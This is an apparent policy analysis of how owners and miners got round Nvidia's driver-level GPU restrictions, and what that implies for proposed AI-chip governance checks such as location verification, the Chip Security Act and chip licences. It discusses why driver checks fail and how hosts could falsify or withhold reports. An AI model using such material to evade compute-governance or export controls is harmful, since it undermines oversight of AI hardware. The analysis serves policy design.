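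PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported that Nvidia first said "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". The company then said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (the firmware that starts the card) prevented users from removing it. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

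Nvidia did not explain the handshake. The word normally means an exchange in which two components verify each other before working together. If Nvidia's handshake worked that way, the card could have rejected an altered driver, which is much more protection than the encoding cap had.

The RTX 3060 went on sale in late February, and within weeks people claimed to have beaten its hash rate limiter. Some of them were actually mining Ravecoin, a cryptocurrency the limiter didn't target, according to Tyson (2021) in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. In mid-March the Japanese site PC Watch reported a real bypass, which involved a beta driver that Nvidia itself had released.

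PC Watch mentioned a special BIOS as well, but according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, owners only had to install the driver. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase each confirmed that the driver restored the card's mining speed. Nvidia admitted that a developer driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter "in some configurations". It withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

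Driver 470.05 was an official Nvidia release, so it would have passed any check that the driver was genuine. The card evidently had no independent way to enforce the mining limit once an official driver stopped applying it. The decision to slow down mining therefore depended on the driver, but the chip and the BIOS may have protected the driver from alteration. TechPowerUp's conclusion that the limiter had been purely driver-based all along goes further than this evidence.

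AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concluded that software security is only as strong as its weakest link. In this case the weakest link was Nvidia's own release process. Nobody had to steal a key or forge a signature to get around the mining limit, and Nvidia could not recall the copies of the driver that people had already downloaded.

Nvidia then revised the limiter, named it Lite Hash Rate and used it on nearly all of the RTX 30 series. Mining software companies, above all NiceHash, had the next successes against it. The table shows Ethereum mining speed on limited cards as a share of the hardware's full speed.

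| Date | What changed | Cards | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia introduces the limiter | RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 by mistake | RTX 3060, in some configurations | About 100% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash partly recovers the speed | Cards with the revised limiter | 70% |
| Early May 2022 | NiceHash fully recovers the speed | Most limited RTX 30 cards | 100% |
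| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash partly recovers the speed | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12 GB | 90% |

The August and early May figures come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022), which also mentions independent confirmation of the full recovery. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* likewise puts nine months between the 70% and the 100%, and says NiceHash was the first to recover everything. The two remaining models, the RTX 3050 and the RTX 3080 12GB, had a third version of the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported a 90% recovery on them less than two weeks later. Miners had previously got about 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

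NiceHash did not say how its program worked. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested that NiceHash wanted to keep Nvidia from fixing the problem, while KitGuru thought it was protecting the method from rival developers. The limiter had to recognize Ethereum mining from the work a program gave the card, and the miners' own suppliers wrote that program. That input is a plausible weak point, though nothing public confirms it. A signature protects the detection code, but it can't stop a program from disguising its work.

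The limiter still held miners back for a while. At 70%, they had recovered only 20 of the 50 percentage points they had lost, and recovering the rest took nine more months. Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022, about four months after the full recovery. A restriction meant to get a company through a temporary shortage can work even if it eventually fails, as long as it lasts long enough to deter some buyers. Nobody seems to have measured how many miners the limiter deterred.

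### Nvidia's published kernel modules

The mining limiter at least made the driver difficult to edit. On Linux, Nvidia has since made one part of the driver much easier to edit. In May 2022 the company published the source code of its kernel modules, starting with driver branch 515, under the GPL and MIT licences. These are standard open-source licences that let anyone change the code and pass on the result, so the ban on modification in the GeForce driver licence could hardly apply to that code.

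Nvidia also invites changes to the code, which it reviews and may include in later drivers. The catalogue Ecosyste.ms counted 1,264 copies of the code made by users on GitHub in October 2024. A copy doesn't imply that its owner has removed a restriction, and some changes make cards work on more kinds of computer. Geerling, in *Nvidia Graphics Cards work on Pi 5 and Rockchip*, used an altered version to run Nvidia cards on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and inexpensive computer.

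At first the published modules were ready for production use only on data-centre cards, and support for GeForce cards was still in early testing. Two years later Nvidia announced that performance had caught up and made the modules the default from driver branch 560. Cards older than Turing have no GSP, so they can't use the modules.

Nvidia may have been able to publish this code safely because sensitive work had moved to the card, though it has not said so. The dependence on the GSP makes this explanation plausible, as does the treatment of confidential computing. According to Nvidia's driver documentation, confidential computing works only with the published modules, even though an owner can rewrite them freely. That requirement is reasonable because Nvidia designed the feature to withstand a dishonest host.

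An owner may not need Nvidia's host software. *Nvidia RTX 5090 runs on macOS with new custom driver* (Sharma, 2026) describes a driver by Tiny Corp that runs a Blackwell card on Apple computers. A limit in Nvidia's driver has no effect on a computer that doesn't run that driver. The card still checks its firmware as usual, whoever wrote the host software.

### Direct transfers between RTX 4090 cards

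The best-known case of users removing an Nvidia restriction through the published modules also involves Tiny Corp's founder, George Hotz. The restriction affects people who run AI models on several graphics cards. A model too big for one card has to be split across several, which then exchange data constantly. The data normally passes through the host's memory on its way from one card to the next. With direct transfers, also called peer-to-peer or P2P, one card reads and writes another's memory without this step.

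In November 2022, a month after the RTX 4090 came out, an owner reported that two of the cards in one computer failed Nvidia's own tests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms GeForce cards lack P2P support* says that Puget Systems, a computer maker, later found the same problem when programs that used direct transfers between cards either failed or corrupted their data. The driver still reported at the time that the cards supported these transfers.

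Nvidia replied months later in the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* that, according to its engineers, the RTX 4090 did not support direct transfers and future drivers would report this correctly. A user in the same thread confirmed that later drivers did, but direct transfers remained unavailable.

The blog post *patching nvidia driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026), by an owner who still had to patch the driver in February 2026, describes the restriction as a way to separate Nvidia's products, though the company did not describe it that way. An academic on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, knew of several laboratories that had built computers with RTX 4090s without realizing that Nvidia had impaired transfers between the cards. The academic had avoided the RTX 4090 partly for this reason, and the laboratory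 ended up with four L40S cards from the professional line.

Hotz's project, tinygrad, then released an altered copy of Nvidia's kernel modules that made direct transfers work on the RTX 4090. On 14 April 2024, sheepymeh (2024) reported in *Low performance when running over NVLink* that it also seemed to work well on RTX 3090s. Hotz had expected this for cards whose BIOS supported a feature that most card makers had added through updates.

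The RTX 4090 was running Nvidia's signed firmware, since the published modules can't work without it. Nobody altered the firmware or forged a signature. The firmware did not stop the transfers, so it either had no rule against them or relied on the host to block them. Signing firmware protects the checks that run in the firmware, and Nvidia had left the check on these transfers in the kernel module.

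The rule that GeForce cards may not make direct transfers depends mainly on whether the card is a GeForce, which the card can detect from its own silicon. Nvidia could therefore probably have enforced this rule on the card more easily than the encoding cap or the passthrough block, which both depend on facts from the host.

Even so, Nvidia does not appear to have moved this restriction out of the driver. A Hacker News commenter could not imagine the company allowing the workaround in the next generation's firmware. But *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a February 2026 forum post about two cards from that generation, describes direct transfers working with an altered kernel module. It reports that the stock driver still blocks these transfers and that volunteers offer a modified version.

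The benefit may be too small for Nvidia to bother. In the test with two RTX 5090s, direct transfers sped up a language model's responses by about 2.7% on average. The tester ran each setting only once, so that gain is uncertain. Direct transfers can matter more in training, when cards exchange more data, but few people do large training runs on GeForce cards.

### Functions that no driver can restore

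Users could not restore NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between cards, to the RTX 4090. Two RTX 3090s can exchange data through NVLink, which is faster than the computer's ordinary expansion slots, but Nvidia left it out of the RTX 40 series. *Jensen Confirms*, by btarunr, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the omission. The altered modules let RTX 4090s exchange data through the ordinary slots, but software can't supply a connection that the card lacks.

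Users are equally unable to enable circuits that Nvidia builds and then permanently disables, such as the RTX 4090's third encoder. This is the strongest kind of restriction by the four tests, because there is no code to alter or key to steal, it doesn't depend on information from the host, and the function is unavailable even if no check blocks it. vgpu_unlock also could not get past an obstacle on the card, which may lie in fuses, firmware or both.

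A Hacker News commenter argued that manufacturers would respond to broken software locks with hardware locks, making products more expensive. The increase would depend on the kind of lock, because blowing a fuse on a chip Nvidia already makes costs very little, while designing a separate chip without the function is expensive.

The larger drawback of silicon is that it is less flexible. Nvidia raised the encoding cap from 2 to 12 on cards that people already owned, which it could not have done if the number were fixed in silicon. A mistake in silicon is also permanent, whereas Nvidia could revise the mining limiter on later cards after its beta driver exposed a way around the original.

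It is also hard to limit one use of a chip in silicon without limiting others. An RTX 3060 uses much of the same hardware to mine Ethereum as to draw a game, so Nvidia could not have disabled mining in silicon without slowing games. Nvidia can remove a connection, reduce the number of processors or lower a speed for everyone, but a rule that depends on what the owner is doing has to run as code. So does a rule that may need to change after the sale, which is why several designs for AI chips rely on signed firmware.

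## Governance checks proposed for AI chips and where they would run

Smuggling is the main reason for the current interest in governance checks. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending chips through other countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026), US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Prosecutors had indicted three others in November 2025 over shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

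Some proposals would have a chip report its location or the software it runs, and people would act on the report. Others would stop the chip from working without a valid licence. The checks would run in different places, from the driver to the chip's own circuits, so they differ in how much they rely on the host.

### A safety certificate in the driver

Under the simplest proposal, Nvidia's CUDA software would refuse to load a model onto a card unless the model came with a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. The idea comes from the certificates that websites use to show browsers that a connection is secure. The proposal concerns open-weight AI models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Their developers can't monitor how people use them, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

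Nobody has a reliable test of whether a model is safe, so the certificate might show only that the model was the developer's original version. Requiring the original version would also block harmless changes by researchers and hobbyists, though the rule could apply only to the most dangerous models. It is unclear who would issue the certificates, or why Nvidia would agree to limit what its customers can run.

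This check would identify the model instead of the card. The argument for putting it in CUDA is that new cards work only with recent CUDA versions, so owners could not avoid the check by keeping an old version. But the check would still run on the owner's computer, and the card would not repeat it.

### Measuring a chip's location

Location checks start from a question that a remote party can partly answer without trusting the host. The strictest version relies on the time a message takes to travel:

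1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal travels both ways, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds is at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is within about 300 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow network, or an owner who delays the reply, can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

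The host software passes the messages along but can't produce the signature. The check depends on the chip keeping its key secret.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in roughly a third of a millisecond, so even small delays inside the computer or the network affect the result. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Singapore or the Malaysian city across the strait.

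### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By early December it was close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. People familiar with the final negotiations said the Act had changed little. Congress still had to vote on the package.

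The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the definition from the March version, which covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. One of these is enough, and Commerce chooses which, so the bill doesn't settle where enforcement happens. Commerce could ask for signed replies from the chip, or accept a program on the host or a visit from an inspector.

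The bill also ties the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. In practice this probably means existing chips and their current firmware, since new circuits take years to reach customers. The March version treats stronger mechanisms separately and sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 version | If the Act became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
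| Commerce requires a basic mechanism | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Commerce writes the rule on reporting failures | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days for each of the first two steps and one year for the assessment. It also obliged Commerce to require the stronger mechanisms if the department found them appropriate, whereas the March version only allows Commerce to do so.

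A chip that failed the check would keep working. The reporting rule would require that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, be notified whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. The rule would allow a reasonable time for repairs and would also cover evidence of tampering. Including failures to confirm matters when a check reports through the host, because an owner can always unplug the computer or block its messages. A rule that covered only chips detected in the wrong place would miss those that stopped reporting.

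Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. The objection applies only to audits, because a server can send its messages at any time.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

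### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of what the bill describes. In December 2025 it announced a service, later named Fleet Intelligence, for companies that run many data-centre GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small program on the host that collects data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The customer can then see how busy its GPUs are and where they are. The agent cannot change how a GPU works, and it is open source, so customers can inspect what it sends.

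Nvidia receives two kinds of evidence this way. The first is ordinary telemetry, such as usage figures, which the agent collects and the service has to trust the host to report accurately. The second is attestation, in which a card signs a statement about its identity and firmware. According to Nvidia's description from May 2026, its attestation service verifies the card's integrity cryptographically against reference records. A dishonest host can withhold the signed statement but can't forge one without the card's key.

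TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation without it. This is a problem for export control because Hopper includes the H200, the most advanced chip that the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

Some of the evidence on location may also come from the machine being checked. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the system as using both server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia has not explained how it will establish location during an audit.

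Fleet Intelligence was optional for all customers until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. This was three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified publicly to a Senate committee about export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for government audits. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

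Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) found no stated penalty for a neocloud that does not comply. The software can't impose one itself because it can't disable a GPU, as TechSpot pointed out when the software first appeared. Nvidia's strongest means of enforcement is probably its control over future deliveries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

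The requirement puts the software on the computers of neoclouds that buy chips openly. A smuggler who buys through a front company has no reason to install it, although a chip that was once in the system and then disappeared would leave a gap in the records.

### Remote use and the Commerce Department's rule

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia without importing anything, and even a perfect location check would show every chip where it is supposed to be.

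In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules to curb the diversion of advanced chips. According to Martin, companies now need a licence to export these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion more likely than usual. TecnoAndroid reports that the rules took effect on 19 November.

These rules work through paperwork before the sale and leave the chip unchanged. As of early December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have issued a rule requiring a location check on the chip. The Chip Security Act would require it to write one.

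### Operating licences and the CNAS plan

A report from a chip is useful only if somebody can act on it, and a government has little power over a chip that is already in a hostile country. For that case, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed operating licences, which are keys that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the authorities learned that a company had obtained chips illegally, they would stop renewing the keys and the chips would stop working.

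A security module, a hardened component on every high-end data-centre AI chip, would let the chip run only if its firmware and software were valid and up to date and any licence the rules required was current. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes to keep their chips running.

CNAS also wants chips to support verification, so that users could prove claims about their work without revealing it. An AI developer might prove, for example, how much computation it used to train a model. The chip would produce the evidence in a protected area that the user could not tamper with.

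Many of the components exist already. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to verify remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But companies seldom design commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS therefore distinguishes three settings by how hard the chip's holder is likely to fight the mechanism:

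- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, the holder has little reason to interfere.
- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, the holder may interfere but wants to avoid getting caught.
- In an *openly adversarial* setting, the holder does not care who knows.

The plan strengthens the protection in stages. In the short term, Nvidia and other makers could send exported chips a firmware update with an early version of the licence, as an extra precaution for shipments already going to risky places. The next step is to make chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a permanent mark. This helps where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware and the holder fears discovery. A mark would not deter a holder who tampers openly, so that holder's chips have to be tamper-proof. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

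Export policy would follow the same stages, with the Commerce Department allowing sales to riskier destinations as a chip's security features improved. A government programme would pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. CNAS also suggested promising chip makers future access to export markets if they built the features, which would cost the government no money.

CNAS intends these mechanisms mainly for data-centre chips. It would prefer that chipmakers keep consumer GPUs out of the scheme by making them more different from data-centre chips, but it allows for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs if the US government starts to control their export.

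### Licences through existing firmware

CNAS's first stage depends on whether chips already on the market can enforce a licence. In 2024 James Petrie, a researcher on hardware security for AI, proposed a minimal design, offline licensing, that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. The firmware would disable the chip unless it held an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a signed message that can reach the chip by any route, including a manually copied file, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection.

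The design needs three features in the hardware:

- *Firmware verification* makes the chip reject firmware without the maker's signature.
- *Rollback protection* makes it reject older firmware, even with a genuine signature. Otherwise the owner could return to a version from before the licence requirement.
- *Secure memory* that survives a loss of power lets the chip remember which licences it has used, so that nobody can use one twice.

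Petrie concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have all three, and thought existing chips could support the scheme within about a year. Someone with physical access and the right equipment could still attack the hardware, but repeating the attack reliably on thousands of chips might be expensive.

Offline licensing checks identity and limits the amount of computing. The host delivers the licence but does not check whether it is valid. A regulator could also estimate how much computing each customer was permitted to do by counting the licences it had issued. Getting the firmware update onto chips that customers already own is the harder part, because the old firmware does not require a licence.

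### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia rejects mechanisms that let an outsider disable a chip. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) responded to calls for such controls and to suspicions that Nvidia's chips already contained them. Nvidia's main argument is that a remote shutdown mechanism is a single point of failure, and an attacker who controlled it could shut down chips in hospital scanners or air-traffic systems. Nvidia also expects such controls to make foreign customers lose trust in American technology.

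Nvidia cites as a historical example the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the government's access discouraged people from trusting the system.

Nvidia defends some remote functions, such as "find my phone", arguing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when Nvidia introduced it, but since the November 2026 announcement it has no longer been optional for foreign neoclouds. It still can't switch anything off.

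Like Nvidia, CNAS rejects secret monitoring and insecure back doors. Its licences would be open to anyone who bought a chip, so Nvidia's objection to secrecy does not apply to them. Nvidia itself sells vGPU software that restricts virtual machines without a licence. Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is stronger. If the organization that renewed the keys were attacked, went bankrupt or came under political pressure, law-abiding customers could lose the use of their chips along with smugglers. Limiting licences to data-centre chips would spare most scanners, cars and game consoles, but hospitals that use a large cloud company's services might still be affected.

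### New hardware

Other designs would build the check into future chips. In 2025 Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG consists of a *guarantee processor*, which sits beside the AI chip and monitors its use, and a *secure enclosure* around both, which protects them against physical tampering.

The guarantee processor's owners and regulators could load new rules as agreements changed, such as a limit on the computation in a training run or a requirement to test a model before releasing it. Because the processor would observe the work directly, it would not depend on the host's description of it. The design would be fully open source, so that rival governments could examine it before relying on it. This makes flexHEGs better suited to an international agreement, in which neither side wants to trust the other's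 chip maker, than to a single country's export controls. They would be hard to build and would need new hardware.

A separate 2025 design by Petrie puts the off-switch in the silicon of the AI chip itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small, independent security blocks, which makers could build from standard circuit components. A block generates a random number, and the licence issuer signs a permission that includes it. The block verifies the signature with a public key and then lets the chip work. The random number prevents old permissions from being reused. Defeating one block would achieve very little, because the others would still stop the chip from working.

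Nvidia calls this kind of control a permanent flaw. Like any limit built into silicon, it would be as hard for the maker to correct as for an owner to remove, and it could not affect chips that customers have already bought.

### What each proposal needs from the host

The table applies the earlier grouping into limits on quantity, checks of identity and checks of surroundings.

| Proposal | Kind of check | Where the decision happens | Who verifies | After a failure | Role of host software |
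|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate check in CUDA | Identity, of the model | Driver on the host | The driver, using an issuer's certificate | The model does not load | Enforces the rule |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity and surroundings | Nvidia's cloud service | Nvidia and the customer, for government audits | No stated penalty, and the chip keeps working | Collects telemetry and carries signed statements |
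| Timed replies under the Chip Security Act | Surroundings | Remote server | Whoever runs the server, reporting to Commerce | Report to Commerce, and the chip keeps working | Carries signed messages |
| Site audits under the Chip Security Act | Surroundings | At the customer's site | Inspectors | Report to Commerce, and the chip keeps working | None |
| CNAS operating licence | Identity | Security module on the chip | Manufacturer or regulator | The chip stops | Carries signed messages |
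| Offline licensing | Identity and quantity | Signed firmware | Regulator | The chip stops | Carries signed messages |
| flexHEG | Any of the three | Guarantee processor | Parties to the agreement | Depends on the rule | Carries signed messages |
| Embedded off-switches | Identity | Circuits in the chip | Licence issuer | The chip stops | Carries signed messages |

Only the CUDA check depends on host software to enforce its rule. Fleet Intelligence enforces nothing, but it relies on the host for part of its evidence. The licence schemes and the timed replies use the host only to relay messages, so a compromised host can at most delay or drop them.

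A chip that needs a licence stops working when none arrives, so an owner who blocks the messages only disables their own chip. A chip that only reports its location keeps working when its reports are lost, so someone outside has to notice that they have stopped and act on it. The reporting rule in the Chip Security Act would provide for this.

Inspections and export licences do not rely on host software. Inspections cost more per chip than a message does, and inspectors need to know where to go. The March version of the Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip sent abroad. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, and CNAS likewise considers some way of tracking who owns each chip necessary to support its licences.

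## The argument from the driver cases to governance checks

The safety certificate in CUDA is the only current proposal that would leave enforcement entirely to host software, but other checks could also end up in host software. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept a software mechanism. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the bill's supporters see "driver-level authentication" as a way to avoid changing firmware. Driver checks are attractive because they can be deployed quickly. Makers keep shipping chips without any mechanism, so O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, especially value measures that can be added to chips already in use. They count a measure as hardware-enabled even if it needs only a firmware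 or driver update.

The history of Nvidia's restrictions suggests that a check in the driver would not be enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. The owner of a computer controls the host, and therefore the driver.
2. One person's analysis of a driver version serves every owner of that version.
3. Nvidia's updates did not restore the restrictions that users had removed.
4. A governance check in the driver would share these features.
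5. The people it had to bind would have at least as much motive and skill as the people who removed Nvidia's restrictions.

So a check that runs only in the driver will not bind an unwilling owner.

A check is "only in the driver" if neither the chip nor anyone outside the building takes part in it. An "unwilling owner" is someone who would break the rule if it benefited them. A driver check could still help owners who want to comply, for example by warning them about a mistake.

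### Restrictions that held

The three main cases are well known because users removed the restrictions. A restriction that held would have produced no patch to download and little news, so the sample leans towards failures and can make driver restrictions look less effective than they are.

Some of Nvidia's restrictions did hold, though. The RTX 4090's third encoder is still off and the RTX 3090 still lacks vGPU, but in both cases the obstacle is on the card. Users got past all the restrictions in host software. There is no known case of a restriction in host software alone that many people wanted to remove and could not, but a search of patches and forum threads would probably miss one. The cases therefore can't show what share of driver restrictions fail.

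The argument does not depend on that figure. An operating system loads whichever library and kernel module its administrator installs, whether or not anyone has ever patched an Nvidia driver. The driver cases show that hobbyists with ordinary equipment have used this control.

Some computers, such as iPhones, don't let their owners control the operating system, and a manufacturer could lock AI servers in the same way. The check would then depend on the server's hardware and signed firmware as well as the driver. People who rent computing power don't control the host either, so a cloud company willing to enforce a rule could run the driver check on its own machines, where customers couldn't remove it. CSIS favours enforcement through cloud companies and wants them to verify their customers, as banks must, and monitor high-risk work.

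### One analysis for many owners

A contributor to the keylase project works out the patch for a new driver once, and everyone with that driver can then download it. A maker could try to prevent this by making copies of its product differ. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs of AI chips, so that an attack on one design would work on only a fraction of all chips. Software should be easier to vary than chips, and Nvidia could in theory build a slightly different driver for each customer.

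Giving each customer a different copy of the driver would have greatly hindered the hobbyists, because each of them would have needed a separate analysis. It would do much less against a large operator, which can run the same copy on thousands of identical servers, so one analysis would cover them all. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to vary the driver from one server to the next, and then neither Nvidia nor the customer could test each copy before deployment. The differences would also have to be deep, because superficial ones would probably not stop a tool like nvlax.

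A commercial operator would probably not share its patch as the hobbyists did, because its competitors would gain from it and the authorities could study it. NiceHash kept its method of defeating the mining limiter secret, perhaps for similar reasons. Secrecy means that fewer owners benefit from each analysis, but it also makes the patch harder for the vendor to counter. Nvidia could read the encoding patch on GitHub and could have designed the next driver to resist it.

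### How hard Nvidia tried

New drivers made more work for the volunteers, but as far as the public record shows, none permanently restored the encoding cap or the passthrough block. This is weak evidence of what a vendor can do, because Nvidia mostly seems not to have been trying hard. It raised the encoding cap, published the source code of its kernel modules, sued nobody, and left the block on direct transfers in the driver for another generation. The only plausible countermeasure on the host was the driver's check for a second hypervisor name, and that check may have been there from the start.

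Nvidia was protecting the price of its professional cards, so it could tolerate some users bypassing its driver limits. A government enforcing an export control would tolerate less of this, and could require or pay for a more determined defence. The third premise therefore rests on evidence from a half-hearted effort.

The mining limiter suggests how much delay Nvidia can gain with more effort. Miners took about 14 months to recover the full speed of most limited cards. A similar delay would help export control less, because a smuggled AI chip can stay useful for years.

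There is also a limit to how well a vendor can protect a check that runs on the owner's machine. *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, by the security company Quarkslab, describes a program that contains everything needed to produce its own secrets as "broken by design". Nvidia's vGPU check was such a program. Quarkslab still recommends obfuscation, deliberately making compiled code hard to follow, because it multiplies the effort an attacker needs. A determined vendor could use it to make a check harder to remove.

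The vendor would have to do this again for every release, while the owner may need to succeed only once, because a company that trains AI models on one type of chip could keep a single driver version for as long as it used the chips. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at around three years, which is a long time to go without security fixes but perhaps acceptable on an isolated network. The company would need a new analysis when it bought the next generation of chips, since those need newer drivers.

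The security module that CNAS proposed would prevent users from staying on an old version, because the chip would not run with outdated software. Altering the driver would not remove this restriction, because the chip would enforce it.

### Checks that report to someone outside

When Nvidia's library refuses a thirteenth video encode, it doesn't report the refusal to anyone. A governance check could report regularly to a server, and the people running the server would notice if the reports stopped. An owner who removed the check would therefore draw attention, which was never a concern for someone patching a media server. This is the best reason to doubt that a governance check would share the weaknesses of Nvidia's restrictions.

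A missing report can indicate tampering only if the chip itself signs the reports. If the driver writes them, an altered driver can keep sending reassuring reports, and the server never sees a gap. But when the chip signs them, the check is no longer in the driver alone. CSIS noted that the Chip Security Act, as introduced, did not say what would happen to users who falsified their telemetry.

Even when a chip really has stopped sending a signal, that doesn't prove someone has moved or tampered with it. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no internet connection by design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for location checks, under which a regulator who can't rule out that a chip is in a forbidden place may assume that it is there.

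Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 exported chips are supposed to report every day, that smugglers have diverted 500 of them, which no longer report, and that 3% of the rest are silent on a given day for innocent reasons. The regulator then sees about 3,500 silent chips, of which one in seven has been diverted. If the regulator waits a month, and nine in ten of the chips that were silent for innocent reasons report again in that time, about 800 chips are still silent, and five in eight of those have been diverted. Waiting makes silence a much better sign of diversion, but it also gives smugglers a month's head start.

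Someone then has to visit the sites or make enquiries. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through global supply chains, so it might not be able to check a list of 800 suspect chips quickly. The work would be easier if the silent chips were concentrated in a few data centres.

### What an operator has to lose

A hobbyist who patched a driver risked a crash and perhaps a breach of the licence, while a company with a data centre risks legal penalties, the loss of technical support and future deliveries, and disclosure by its own staff. Many people would have to know about an altered driver on thousands of servers, and any of them could report it. A letter was enough to stop Sakura Internet, and for a company like that, a weak check combined with a legal duty might work well.

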